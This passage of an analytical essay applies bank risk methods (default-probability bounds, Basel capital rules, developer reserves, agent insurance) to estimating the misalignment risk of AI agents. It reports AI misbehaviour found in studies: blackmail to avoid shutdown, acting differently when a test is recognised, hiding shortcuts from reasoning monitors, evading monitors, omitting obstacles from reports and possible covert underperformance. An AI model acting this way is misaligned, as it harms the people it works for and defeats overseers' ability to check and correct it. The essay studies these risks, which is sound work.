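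Some of the harm would not appear in any firm's exposure. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had decided independently. No employer lost anything, so a limit on each employer's losses would not have helped those applicants.

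## Estimating the probability of misalignment without past losses

A firm can cap exposure without estimating a probability of default (PD). But to decide how much to spend on preventing failures, and whether to run agents at all, it needs some idea of how likely failures are. The example firm has so far assumed 0.04% without evidence. Banks have a milder version of this problem when they lend to governments, other banks and a few very large projects, because such borrowers may go years without a default. Estimating from that record alone would give a PD of zero, which is not credible.

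### The highest PD that fits a clean record

In *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, Pluto and Tasche (2005) proposed a way around this. They report the highest PD that is still reasonably consistent with the record, rather than the most likely PD. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, describes this method as widely used.

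Suppose 1,000 independent agents run for a year and none of them defaults. If each has a PD of p, the chance that all 1,000 get through the year is (1 − p)^1000. With a PD of 0.1%, that chance is 37%, so a clean year would be no surprise. With a PD of 1% it is 0.004%, which is hard to square with what happened. At 95% confidence, the method keeps every PD that would give a clean year at least a 5% chance:

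(1 − p)^1000 ≥ 0.05

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%

When there are many agents, dividing 3 by their number gives almost the same answer. The result means that if the true PD were above 0.3%, a clean year would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true PD is below 0.3%.

Pluto and Tasche give an example of 800 borrowers with no defaults: 100 in the best grade, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst. They assume only that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. For the worst grade, they can use only its own 300 borrowers, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on the default probability. The best grade is assumed to be no riskier than the others, so they pool all 800 borrowers and get a bound of 0.37%. If three of the 800 had defaulted, the bound for the best grade would be 0.97%, even if none of the three were in that grade.

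The bound depends heavily on the confidence level. For the best grade, it is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels but say the choice takes judgement, and suggest that supervisors might set one level for everybody. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) gives a method that needs no confidence level. If the bank treats every PD as equally likely before it looks at the record, 1,000 independent borrowers without a default give an estimate of about 0.1%.

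### A thousand agents that count as one

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model and would all fail together. The chance of a clean year is no longer (1 − p)^1000 but simply 1 − p, because only one thing can go wrong:

1 − p ≥ 0.05

p ≤ 95%

With a single observation, the bound always equals the confidence level, so a firm that chose 95% gets a bound of 95%, and one that chose 50% gets 50%. The clean year therefore provides almost no information about the probability of misalignment.

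Most fleets will lie somewhere in between. Pluto and Tasche handle this with Vasicek's model. They work out the chance of a clean year for each value of the common factor F, average over all the values, and require the average to be at least 5%:

Average over F of (1 − PD given F)^1000 ≥ 0.05

PD given F = N[(G(p) − √R × F) / √(1 − R)]

For the 800 borrowers, a correlation R of 12%, the lowest that Basel II used for companies, raises the bound from 0.37% to 1.31%. The same calculation for 1,000 agents gives:

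| Correlation between agents | 95% upper bound on PD | Independent agents that would give the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.12 | 1.1% | about 270 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | about 140 |
| 0.5 | 14% | about 19 |
| 0.8 | 52% | about 4 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 |

The bound rises because correlation concentrates failures in a few very bad years and leaves most years with none. The firm should therefore expect a given year to have no failures even if the average PD is high.

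Waiting longer helps banks a lot. If the 800 borrowers go five years without a default, their bound falls from 1.31% to 0.16%. But Pluto and Tasche get this result by assuming that economic conditions in the first year have almost nothing to do with those in the fifth. A flaw in a model doesn't go away with time as a recession does. If model A has a hidden aim and no occasion to act on it, its owner may learn little more from five years without incident than from one.

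The example firm cannot collect enough observations to support a low PD, even under generous assumptions. If its two models fail independently, they give it two observations a year. The 95% upper bound on the PD is then 78% after one clean year and 26% after five, counting each year as fresh evidence. To support a PD of 0.04%, the firm would need about 7,500 clean observations, or some 3,700 years. If its 200 agents were independent of each other, it would need 37 years, which is still longer than anyone will run the same agents.

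Pooling records with other firms helps with some failures but not others. A thousand firms that run model A for a year have still observed only one model, so their pooled record provides little evidence about its hidden aims. The same pooled record would be useful evidence about hijackings, because an attacker usually has to reach each firm separately.

### How banks lost the right to model rare losses

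Operational risk may be a closer match than credit risk for the authority delegated to AI agents. It covers bank losses from failures such as embezzlement, hacking, faulty systems and unauthorised trades, and an agent that misuses its authority resembles a rogue trader more than a borrower who defaults. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital for such losses, provided their supervisors approved.

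The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* sets out the conditions. The model had to meet a standard comparable to the one for loans, a 99.9% confidence level over one year. It had to combine the bank's own losses, relevant outside losses, scenarios drawn up with experts, and indicators of how well the bank controlled its business. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Where it had seen few losses but rare ones could be very large, the rules let it give more weight to the scenarios and control indicators.

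A bank could use five years of data, plus its experts' opinions, to estimate a loss that occurs once in a thousand years. In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing this option because it was inherently complex and banks' modelling practices varied so widely that nobody could compare the results. These problems made banks' reported risks more variable and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. The European Union has since removed the option from its rules too, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations* (2025).

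The replacement, set out in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, took effect in January 2023 and starts from a measure of the bank's size taken from its accounts. A bank measured at €2 billion takes 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, which comes to €270 million. It then compares this figure with 15 times its average annual operational losses. If its losses average €18 million, the two figures match and the requirement stays at €270 million. The requirement rises and falls with average losses.

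The averages have to come from ten years of good records, covering every loss of €20,000 or more. Banks moving to the new approach may start with five years. A bank with less than five years of good data normally calculates its requirement from its size alone, and so do the smallest banks. A national supervisor can also decide that past losses won't affect the requirement for any bank in the country.

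This method is crude, and *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) criticises the 2016 version as unstable and insensitive to risk. Where losses don't count towards required capital, a careful bank and a careless one of the same size hold the same amount. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that banks were redeploying the old models for "Pillar 2", the part of the rules under which supervisors review each bank individually. That seems about the right use for them, because a supervisor can question one bank's experts about their scenarios but can't treat the figures from fifty banks' scenarios as comparable.

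No firm has five years of loss data on anything like today's agents. Under the committee's logic, every firm would therefore fall back on size, perhaps by setting aside a fixed percentage of the authority it delegates. American bank regulators have not yet addressed the question. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that their April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI.

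### What could stand in for loss data

Insurers normally have loss records, but they have few claims involving AI agents. The remaining sources are tests, public incident reports, developers' own findings and expert opinion, none of which measures a PD.

Behavioural tests come closest to measuring this probability. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models in a fictional company where they could read the staff's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the model few other options, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is therefore the chance of misconduct given a very unusual situation, while a PD also depends on how often the situation arises, which the test doesn't measure. If one agent in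 10,000 faced something like it each year, it would add about 0.01 percentage points to the PD. If one in 100 did, it would add about 1 percentage point.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, partly fills that gap. It includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating the model's use in the company's own coding work. This is the right approach because it starts from situations that really occur. A firm whose agents pay invoices would have to repeat the simulation with its own work.

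Incident databases record real harm, but they can't supply a rate because they don't measure how much AI is used. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm involving AI, 56% more than for 2023. If the use of AI doubled in that year, incidents per use fell by about a fifth. The entries also include deepfakes and other cases in which a person misused an AI system that did as instructed, and they omit incidents that firms noticed but didn't disclose. A bank's loss database also omits undiscovered fraud, but the bank knows how many accounts it has and can calculate recorded losses per account.

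In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have seen an improvement while missing a larger share of them. Shortcuts in training tasks are very different from misuse of a firm's money, but the figures are direct evidence that the count of visible failures can fall while the share of hidden ones grows.

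Other findings by developers help show how much damage a model could do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A firm should take that capability into account when it estimates its exposure at default (EAD), but it is not evidence about the PD.

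Expert forecasts at least come as probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%. The second event is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered which version. Neither question has much bearing on a purchasing agent this year. Experts could give more useful forecasts on a question that someone can later settle, such as whether a named model will misuse its spending authority at any of a thousand firms by next December.

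### Evidence that expires

Even good evidence about a model loses value when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI published its safety card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two smaller models that followed later that month, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) covers an update to both on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the card for GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November. A firm that always moved to the newest flagship model would have had 75 days with GPT-6 Astra, or a fifth of one yearly observation, which supports a 95% upper bound above 99.99%.

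Some evidence carries over from one release to the next. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's record is presumably some guide to theirs. However, the more two models have in common, the more likely they are to share a flaw that neither has yet shown.

Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk can also change while its model stays the same, such as when the agent gains new tools or passwords or its surroundings change. They propose a standard profile for each deployed agent that states what the agent may do, what evidence supports that claim, when the claim expires and which changes cancel it. This would stop a firm from relying on tests of a system it no longer runs. The profile would not supply a PD, and the paper makes clear that it is a claim with evidence attached, not a score.

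When thousands of staff build agents on one internal platform, a fault in a common component would affect every agent at once and might not appear in any agent's profile. Hsu and colleagues therefore want the platform to have its own profile, and they cancel the profiles of all its agents if the platform breaks its limits. In banking terms, they don't treat the agents as independent observations.

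### Models that recognise a test

These estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. These figures don't prove that recognising the test caused the lower rate, because what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But they are reason enough not to treat 6.5% as a rate for real use.

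The problem persists as models improve. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A firm therefore can't tell from the better workplace scores whether the model behaves better at work or more often recognises a simulated workplace.

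In September, OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that if the model covertly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise that it is being tested. In an invented example, a firm initially puts the probability that a model is misaligned at 10%. A well-aligned model passes a set of tests 99% of the time. A misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it mistakes the tests for real work, and 99% of the time if it recognises them as tests. If a misaligned model would never recognise the tests, a pass lowers the firm's estimate from 10% to 2.2%. If it would recognise them 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.3%. Running more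 tests of the same kind won't help much, because a model that recognised the first set will probably recognise the next.

A failed test is still informative even if the model recognized that it was being tested. Recognizing tests also threatens the one assumption that Pluto and Tasche rely on, that the ranking from safest to riskiest is correct. If a firm ranked its models by test results, the model best at recognizing tests might be ranked safest.

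### Deciding with a range of PDs

Banks have never had enough data on rare disasters either, so they ask experts, run stress tests and proceed anyway. Nagaraj and Lee are in the same position, since they describe fitting their model to data from real deployments as the central open problem. It would be unreasonable to hold AI agents to a standard that banks have never met.

But a bank's experts can check their estimates against actual losses. The old operational-risk rules required banks to compare their scenarios with losses over time, and banking has a long history of rogue traders and failed computer systems. If an expert estimates that a large fraud happens once in 20 years, later losses can prove the estimate wrong. Estimates about misaligned agents can't yet be checked this way. Even with banking's long history of losses, judgements differed so much between banks that the Basel Committee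 stopped using them to set minimum capital, because judgement is a poor basis for comparing firms, though it is good enough for a firm to run its own business.

Stress tests need no PD, and a firm can also run one in reverse by asking what it would take to lose everything it can absorb. The example firm would lose its full $10 million only if all 200 agents used their entire $50,000 limits and it recovered nothing, or if some agents exceeded their limits. This gives the firm a reason to check that the limits hold, but no way to estimate how much that check is worth.

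For that the firm needs a PD, but a rough one may do. Suppose the firm could buy a control that would cut its loss from a failure of model A by two-thirds, from $3,075,000 to $1,025,000. The expected saving is the PD multiplied by $2,050,000:

| PD of model A | Expected saving per year | Worth $500 a year? | Worth $20,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | $82 | No | No |
| 0.04% | $820 | Yes | No |
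| 0.4% | $8,200 | Yes | No |
| 4% | $82,000 | Yes | Yes |

At $500 a year, the control pays for itself if the PD is above about 0.024%. The firm should buy it, because no record it could collect in its lifetime would justify confidence that the PD is lower than that. At $20,000 a year, the break-even PD is about 1%. People who put the PD at 0.04% and at 0.4% would both decline the control, so the firm can skip that argument and ask only whether 1% is plausible.

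The same calculation applies to the decision to use agents at all. If the fleet earns the firm $1 million a year, and a failure of both models would cost $4.1 million, the agents are worth having as long as each model's PD is below about 24%. A firm that runs them is assuming the PD is below that level. Most people would probably assume the same, but they would be relying on judgement, because even five years without a failure would leave the 95% upper bound at 26%.

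In these break-even figures, a loss of $2 million is 2,000 times as bad as a loss of $1,000. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb a loss of $10 million. A firm that can absorb only $2 million should pay much more for the control than the break-even figure in the table, because the control would keep a failure of model A from bankrupting it.

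## A proposal to make AI developers hold capital

The break-even figures for a firm's safeguards include only the firm's own losses. If a model fails at a thousand firms, its developer may bear little of their losses, so it has less reason than the firms do to pay for a safer model. In a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, Peter Chatwell, a former macro trader at an investment bank who now works on explainable AI, proposed a remedy modelled on the Basel rules. AI developers would have to hold capital against the risk that their models are misaligned, with the most required for capable models that nobody can verify.

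### Three tiers

Chatwell sets the reserve as a percentage of token revenue, which is what a developer earns by selling its models' output. (Developers usually price output by the token, a short piece of text.) The percentages are illustrative:

| Type of system | Evidence of safety | Reserve as a share of token revenue | Reserve on revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded and specialised | Formal verification of more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
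| General, with audits | Standard tests, outside attempts to make the model misbehave, some formal proof | 5–10% | $0.5–1 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning nobody can verify | Little or no formal proof | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

The last column treats all of OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as token revenue, using the figure in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so the top tier would have tied up an amount equal to 18% to 32% of that loss. The company could probably have provided this amount, since it held $73 billion early in the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*.

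A regulator would have to decide which period's revenue to base the reserve on. Bank capital is a standing amount that a bank tops up as it grows, so a year's revenue seems the natural choice. OpenAI ended September with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, which would put its top-tier reserve at $10 billion to $17.5 billion.

The incentive comes from the difference in reserve requirements between tiers. Suppose each dollar in reserve costs the developer 10 cents a year in forgone returns from other investments. On revenue of $50 billion, moving from a 20% reserve to a 10% reserve would free $5 billion and save $500 million a year. The developer would gain by spending anything up to that amount on audits, proofs and safer designs. Chatwell also expects investors to mark down developers with large reserves, and thinks the scheme would help alignment researchers inside these companies.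 Their pay includes company stock, which gives them a reason not to slow the company down, but with a reserve in place, making a model easier to verify would save the company money.

Chatwell expects the reserve for a high-risk model to grow faster than token revenue as AI becomes more capable. Under the tiers, however, a 35% reserve grows exactly as fast as revenue, and it would outpace revenue only if regulators kept raising the percentage.

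### Why a reserve instead of liability

A developer would have to build up a reserve before any harm occurred, whereas fines and lawsuits come afterward. Chatwell doubts that the threat of a fine would lead developers to save for it voluntarily, because idle money lowers the return on shareholders' equity. Chatwell also doubts that insurance premiums could keep up with changing risks, since that would require an active market in protection against misalignment, and it's unclear who would sell any.

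Another argument for a reserve is that a court can't collect more than a developer has. A company that loses $10.9 billion a quarter might be bankrupt before a judge orders it to pay anyone, but a protected reserve would still be available to the victims.

A bank-style capital rule would not by itself protect victims, because a bank is free to lend out its capital. A developer that raises most of its money by selling shares might satisfy such a rule without changing anything, and could spend the money on computers. The reserve would have to be a separate pool of safe assets that the developer can't use, and a regulator would have to define what kind of event would release them.

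### Revenue is a poor measure of authority

Suppose the example firm pays the developer of model A $1,000 a year for each of its 150 agents. At 35%, the developer would hold $52,500 in reserve for this customer. If model A fails, the firm loses $3,075,000, so the reserve would cover less than 2% of the loss. Pooling reserves across customers wouldn't help, because a shared model can fail for all of them at once. With a thousand such customers, the reserve would be $52.5 million and the loss about $3.1 billion.

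If the firm then raised each agent's limit from $50,000 to $500,000, its exposure would grow tenfold while its token bill stayed about the same. A customer that uses the same model to write long novels might pay far more for tokens and delegate no authority.

Revenue also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. If a developer halved the price of a model and customers used it just as much, the reserve would halve. OpenAI has cut prices on two of its latest models and subsidises hundreds of millions of non-paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. It also earns advertising revenue, which is on course for $1 billion a year according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. A regulator would have to decide whether to include that revenue when setting the reserve.

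Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, so its top-tier reserve would be $3.4 billion to $5.9 billion, well above OpenAI's. Part of that difference would come from how the two companies count revenue. As Dina notes, Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

A developer that gives its model away would hold no reserve. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that open-source and Chinese competitors, only a few months behind the leading developers, offer comparable models for free. If the reserve made paid models more expensive, some customers would switch to models with no reserve behind them.

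Bank regulators have already tried something similar. Under the old Basic Indicator Approach, which Better Regulation reproduces, a bank's capital for operational risk was a fixed percentage of its average gross income over three years. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2014) proposed replacing gross income with a statistically better measure. KPMG (2014) explains that the committee had found that the old method wrongly assumed operational risk rises in proportion to revenue. On average, the simple methods had also set capital too low. Gross income at least roughly indicated how much business a bank did. Token revenue is probably a worse guide to delegated authority, because the developer doesn't decide how much authority its customers give their agents and may not know.

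Chatwell mentions putting the requirement on the companies that use AI instead, which would avoid much of this. The example firm knows its agents' limits and can estimate its exposure at default (EAD) at $8.2 million. A 35% reserve on that would be $2.87 million, nearly enough to cover a failure of model A, and it would rise if the firm raised its limits. Developers would then compete on alignment as well as on price and intelligence, because a safer model would save their customers money. But a firm with 200 agents can't inspect or retrain the models they run on, so it would need someone else to tell it which model is safer.

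### Harm that capital cannot absorb

Mordechai, a commenter on the post, objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that the financial impact is tangible and is probably "the only stick" policymakers have. That seems wrong, because governments can also forbid things, as they do when they stop a company from selling an untested drug no matter how much money it has in reserve.

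Nagaraj and Lee go further than Mordechai and argue that capital has no counterpart for AI agents at all. One reason they give is that lost dollars, leaked records and broken rules have no common unit, which is also why they treat these harms separately. Bank losses and bank capital are both measured in money, but any exchange rate between these harms would hide a value judgement inside a number. This objection is good when the harm falls on other people, but weaker for the firm's own costs, such as fines and lost customers, which the firm already counts in dollars.

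They also argue that an extra $1 million of capital offsets $1 million of loss wherever the loss arises, but that safeguards don't work this way. A firm can't use spare human reviewers in place of backups. The benefit of adding to a safeguard also depends on how much of it the firm already has. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first units of human review each cut the 99% value at risk (VaR) by $4,056, but when there was already a lot of review, another unit cut it by only $589. This shows that safeguards are not a kind of capital, but a firm could still have both. Banks have vaults, auditors and passwords, which can't replace one another, and they also hold capital against the losses that these safeguards don't prevent.

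The remaining reason is that some harm is irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee give the examples of a stolen dataset, an irrevocable payment and the destruction of a working computer system. The payment is a poor example because a firm with enough money can survive it. The bank also loses its $320,000 for good when the small manufacturer defaults, but capital lets it go on paying its own debts. The dataset is a better example, since no sum of money makes leaked medical records private again. Money might not help in the cases that worried Mordechai either, because there might be nobody left to compensate.

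### Prevention in place of a buffer

Nagaraj and Lee would make all irreversible harm impossible, as they would irreversible transfers. Where a bank calculates its capital, they would have the firm look for the cheapest set of safeguards that keeps each kind of harm within its limit, even under the worst of several attacks.

In the proposal's example, a unit of review costs 1, a unit of reversibility costs 1.2, and removing every irreversible action from the agent's reach costs 4. The cheapest acceptable combination has 2.01 units of review and 2.42 of reversibility, and removes 99.1% of the irreversible actions, for a total cost of 8.88. Removing these actions is the most expensive safeguard, but the firm has to remove nearly all of them because review and reversibility can't reduce irreversible losses. A simpler rule that allowed irreversible harm in at most one session in 1,000 would require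 removing only about 90% of them. The limit on expected shortfall (ES) is stricter because it also depends on how large the losses are.

This result again assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee admit that review can partly substitute for prevention if it stops some of these actions, but it would have to stop more than 98% of the simulation's irreversible transfers to meet the $2,500 limit.

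However, a firm with capital could choose a higher limit. The median transfer in the simulation is $80,000, so the example firm's $10 million could absorb 125 of them. Whether the firm should rely on a buffer depends on how often such losses happen. Nagaraj and Lee estimate that review alone would leave about 660 irreversible events a year in a deployment with a million sessions. At $80,000 each, they would cost about $53 million. Losses that happen almost twice a day are a running cost, and no bank would hold capital against them instead of stopping them. If the same transfer happened once in ten years, a firm might sensibly let the agent keep its permission and hold capital against the loss.

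Even for harm that money can't compensate, a reserve could still be useful because holding it costs the developer money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. The incentive therefore doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue. Nagaraj and Lee give a reason for such an incentive in a later chapter on cyberattacks, where they find that firms whose systems can infect one another spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to the other firms. A charge on dangerous permissions could correct this. But a tax would do the same, so the case for a reserve in particular rests on the harms that money can at least partly compensate.

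### What banks did with their own risk weights

The incentive works only if developers find it easier to make a model safer than to make it look safer. Banks were also tempted to look safer when Basel II let them calculate required capital from their own estimates of the probability of default (PD), because a lower PD meant a lower risk weight and therefore less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened in Germany after the change in 2007. Supervisors approved the new models one group of loans at a time, so for several years two banks could lend to the same company and estimate the same PD, while only one bank's required capital depended on its estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

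These estimates were also lower than the actual default rates, which would have required the banks to hold €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on the loans still awaiting approval, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. Underreporting was worst where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks that were short of capital and on loans to companies with low PDs, where a small reduction in PD saved the most capital.

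The problem was concentrated in new loans. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform understated 2009 default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs for loans made in the year before. The PD of an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered their estimates for old customers. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to target it. They acknowledge other possible explanations, but under all of them the banks still have too little capital.

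Chatwell recognizes that the tiers would need measures that resist gaming and proposes that independent researchers produce or check them. That should prevent the crudest kind of underreporting, but a developer could still train its model to do well on whatever the researchers measure. The German results suggest expecting trouble at the boundary between the top and middle tiers, where a slightly flattering result would be worth the most because it could move a developer into the middle tier and halve its reserve.

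The 80% threshold for verified outputs is also flawed because it counts all outputs equally. An agent that makes 9,900 verified stock lookups and 100 unverified payments has 99% coverage, even though all of the danger is in the payments. Chatwell accepts that formal verification alone doesn't establish alignment and would combine it with behavioural tests, but a model may detect that it is being tested.

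Gaming would also be harder to detect than it was in Germany. Behn and colleagues could show that the PDs were too low by comparing them with how many of thousands of companies later defaulted. If a developer gamed the rules to get a lower tier, years could pass before a failure revealed it.

Regulators responded to doubts about banks' models by limiting how much the models could lower capital requirements. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that the final Basel III package set a floor of 72.5%, so a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. The same floor would keep a 20% AI reserve from falling below 14.5%. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could then free at most $2.75 billion by leaving the top tier, rather than the $5 billion it could free if its reserve fell to 10%. This would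 make gaming less profitable, but it would also reduce the reward for real improvements in safety.

American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes a single approach for the largest banks that uses standardised methods for credit risk. The proposal leaves out the Basel floor, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*. In National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, questions whether regulators can measure operational risk accurately with a complex formula and asks for comments on something simpler. The simplest rule for AI developers would be one percentage for every model. That would prevent developers from gaming their tier, but it would also give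 them no capital savings for making a model safer.

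## Underwriting AI agents: the Agentic Risk Standard and insurers

Chatwell doubted that anyone would sell protection against misaligned AI. Several companies now sell insurance that covers some failures of AI agents, and researchers have designed a way to insure a single transaction by an agent. In both cases a third party takes on the risk for a fee.

### Insuring one transaction

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for who holds the money and who pays whom when someone hires an AI agent. The standard separates jobs that risk only a fee from jobs that also risk the user's own money.

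If an agent makes slides, the user can lose only the fee for the work. A third party holds the fee in escrow and pays the agent's provider once someone has checked the slides. But if an agent trades shares, the user has to hand over the money for the shares before anyone can check the result. Holding the fee in escrow doesn't protect that money, so an underwriter can offer to insure it.

The line between these jobs is not always clear, because the exposure, in banking terms, can be far larger than the fee even if the agent never handles money. Hua and colleagues class filing a tax return as a job that risks only the fee, but they also note that a mistake in the return can lead to penalties and audits. A programming agent may also handle no money yet be able to delete a company's database.

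In the running example, a user called Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. His assistant, an AI agent, offers another company's agent a fee of $0.50, but that agent asks for $2 and gets it.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Both sides sign terms that define success and set the $2 fee |
| Escrow | Andy's side locks up the $2 |
| Quote | An underwriter offers to insure the $10 for a premium of $0.20, if the provider puts up $1 as collateral |
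| Acceptance | Andy pays the $0.20 and the provider locks up the $1 |
| Release | The $10 goes to the agent once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve |
| Execution | The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt |
| Evaluation | An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement |
| If the exchange succeeded | The provider receives the $2 and gets its $1 back |
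| If it failed in a way the policy covers | Andy gets the $2 back and claims the loss, up to the policy's limit, and the provider can lose its $1 |

If the provider refuses to put up collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but only after signing to accept the whole risk.

The underwriter can calculate its expected loss the same way banks do. If the $10 disappears, the underwriter pays Andy $10 and keeps the $1 of collateral, so it loses $9, or 90% of the exposure. A premium of $0.20 covers that loss on average if the chance of it is at most about 2.2%, because 0.022 × 0.9 × $10 is roughly $0.20.

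The signed agreement also helps to determine when an agent has defaulted. Andy and the provider agree in advance what counts as failure, and the evaluator's decision sets the date of default. This works well for a currency exchange, which leaves a bank receipt, but less well for a job such as "improve our website". Nobody has to work out whether the agent had bad aims or misread the instructions, so the premium covers honest mistakes as well as misuse and can't serve as an estimate of the probability of misalignment.

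### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme by simulating 5,000 jobs that each put a user's money at risk. The typical job involved about $55, but a few much larger ones raised the average to about $112. The chance of failure averaged 15%. They chose these numbers to stress-test the rules, not to match any real market.

The simulated users estimated their expected loss from a provider's last 100 transactions and bought insurance if it exceeded the premium. Providers were 90% likely to put up collateral if the amount was negligible and 10% likely if it equalled the user's whole stake. When a provider refused, half of the users went ahead without insurance and the rest cancelled.

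When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged only its expected loss, users insured 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61% compared with a market without insurance. Doubling the premium cut the insured share to 12.6% and the reduction in losses to 24%. These losses exclude the premiums users paid, so the 61% overstates how much better off they are. If premiums only match expected payouts, users as a group pay for their own compensation, and their net gain is the collateral that failing providers forfeit.

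The underwriter ended $1,412 in debt when it added no margin to its premiums. It ended with $3,419 at a 10% margin and $9,431 at a 60% margin, the best result from varying the margin alone. Hua and colleagues conclude that the underwriter needs a margin. They are surely right, but the debt looks like bad luck, because an underwriter that charges exactly its expected loss should break even on average.

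Misjudging risk did far more damage. At the extreme, the underwriter detected no risk, so it charged nothing. Users then insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483. High demand for an agent insurance product may therefore mean that its price is too low.

Hua and colleagues also varied how quickly the required collateral rose with a job's estimated risk. Depending on the schedule, users insured 10.6% to 30.1% of jobs, and the number of failures fell by 7% to 31%. Part of that fall came from jobs that never took place because the provider refused to put up collateral. Providers' willingness to put up collateral was an assumption, so the simulation can't show how many real providers would take part.

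Hua and colleagues leave pricing to others. They call risk modelling the bottleneck, and their standard accepts whatever premium an underwriter quotes. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) address pricing in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* because, they argue, losses caused by agents are still not clearly assigned, priced or transferred.

### The underwriter's own concentration

In the simulation, each job fails independently of the others. This leaves out correlated failures, the main danger for anyone who insures many agents on one model. The $9,431 that the underwriter earned with a 60% margin would cover the total loss of about 84 average jobs without collateral, and a flaw in a shared model could cause that many losses in an afternoon.

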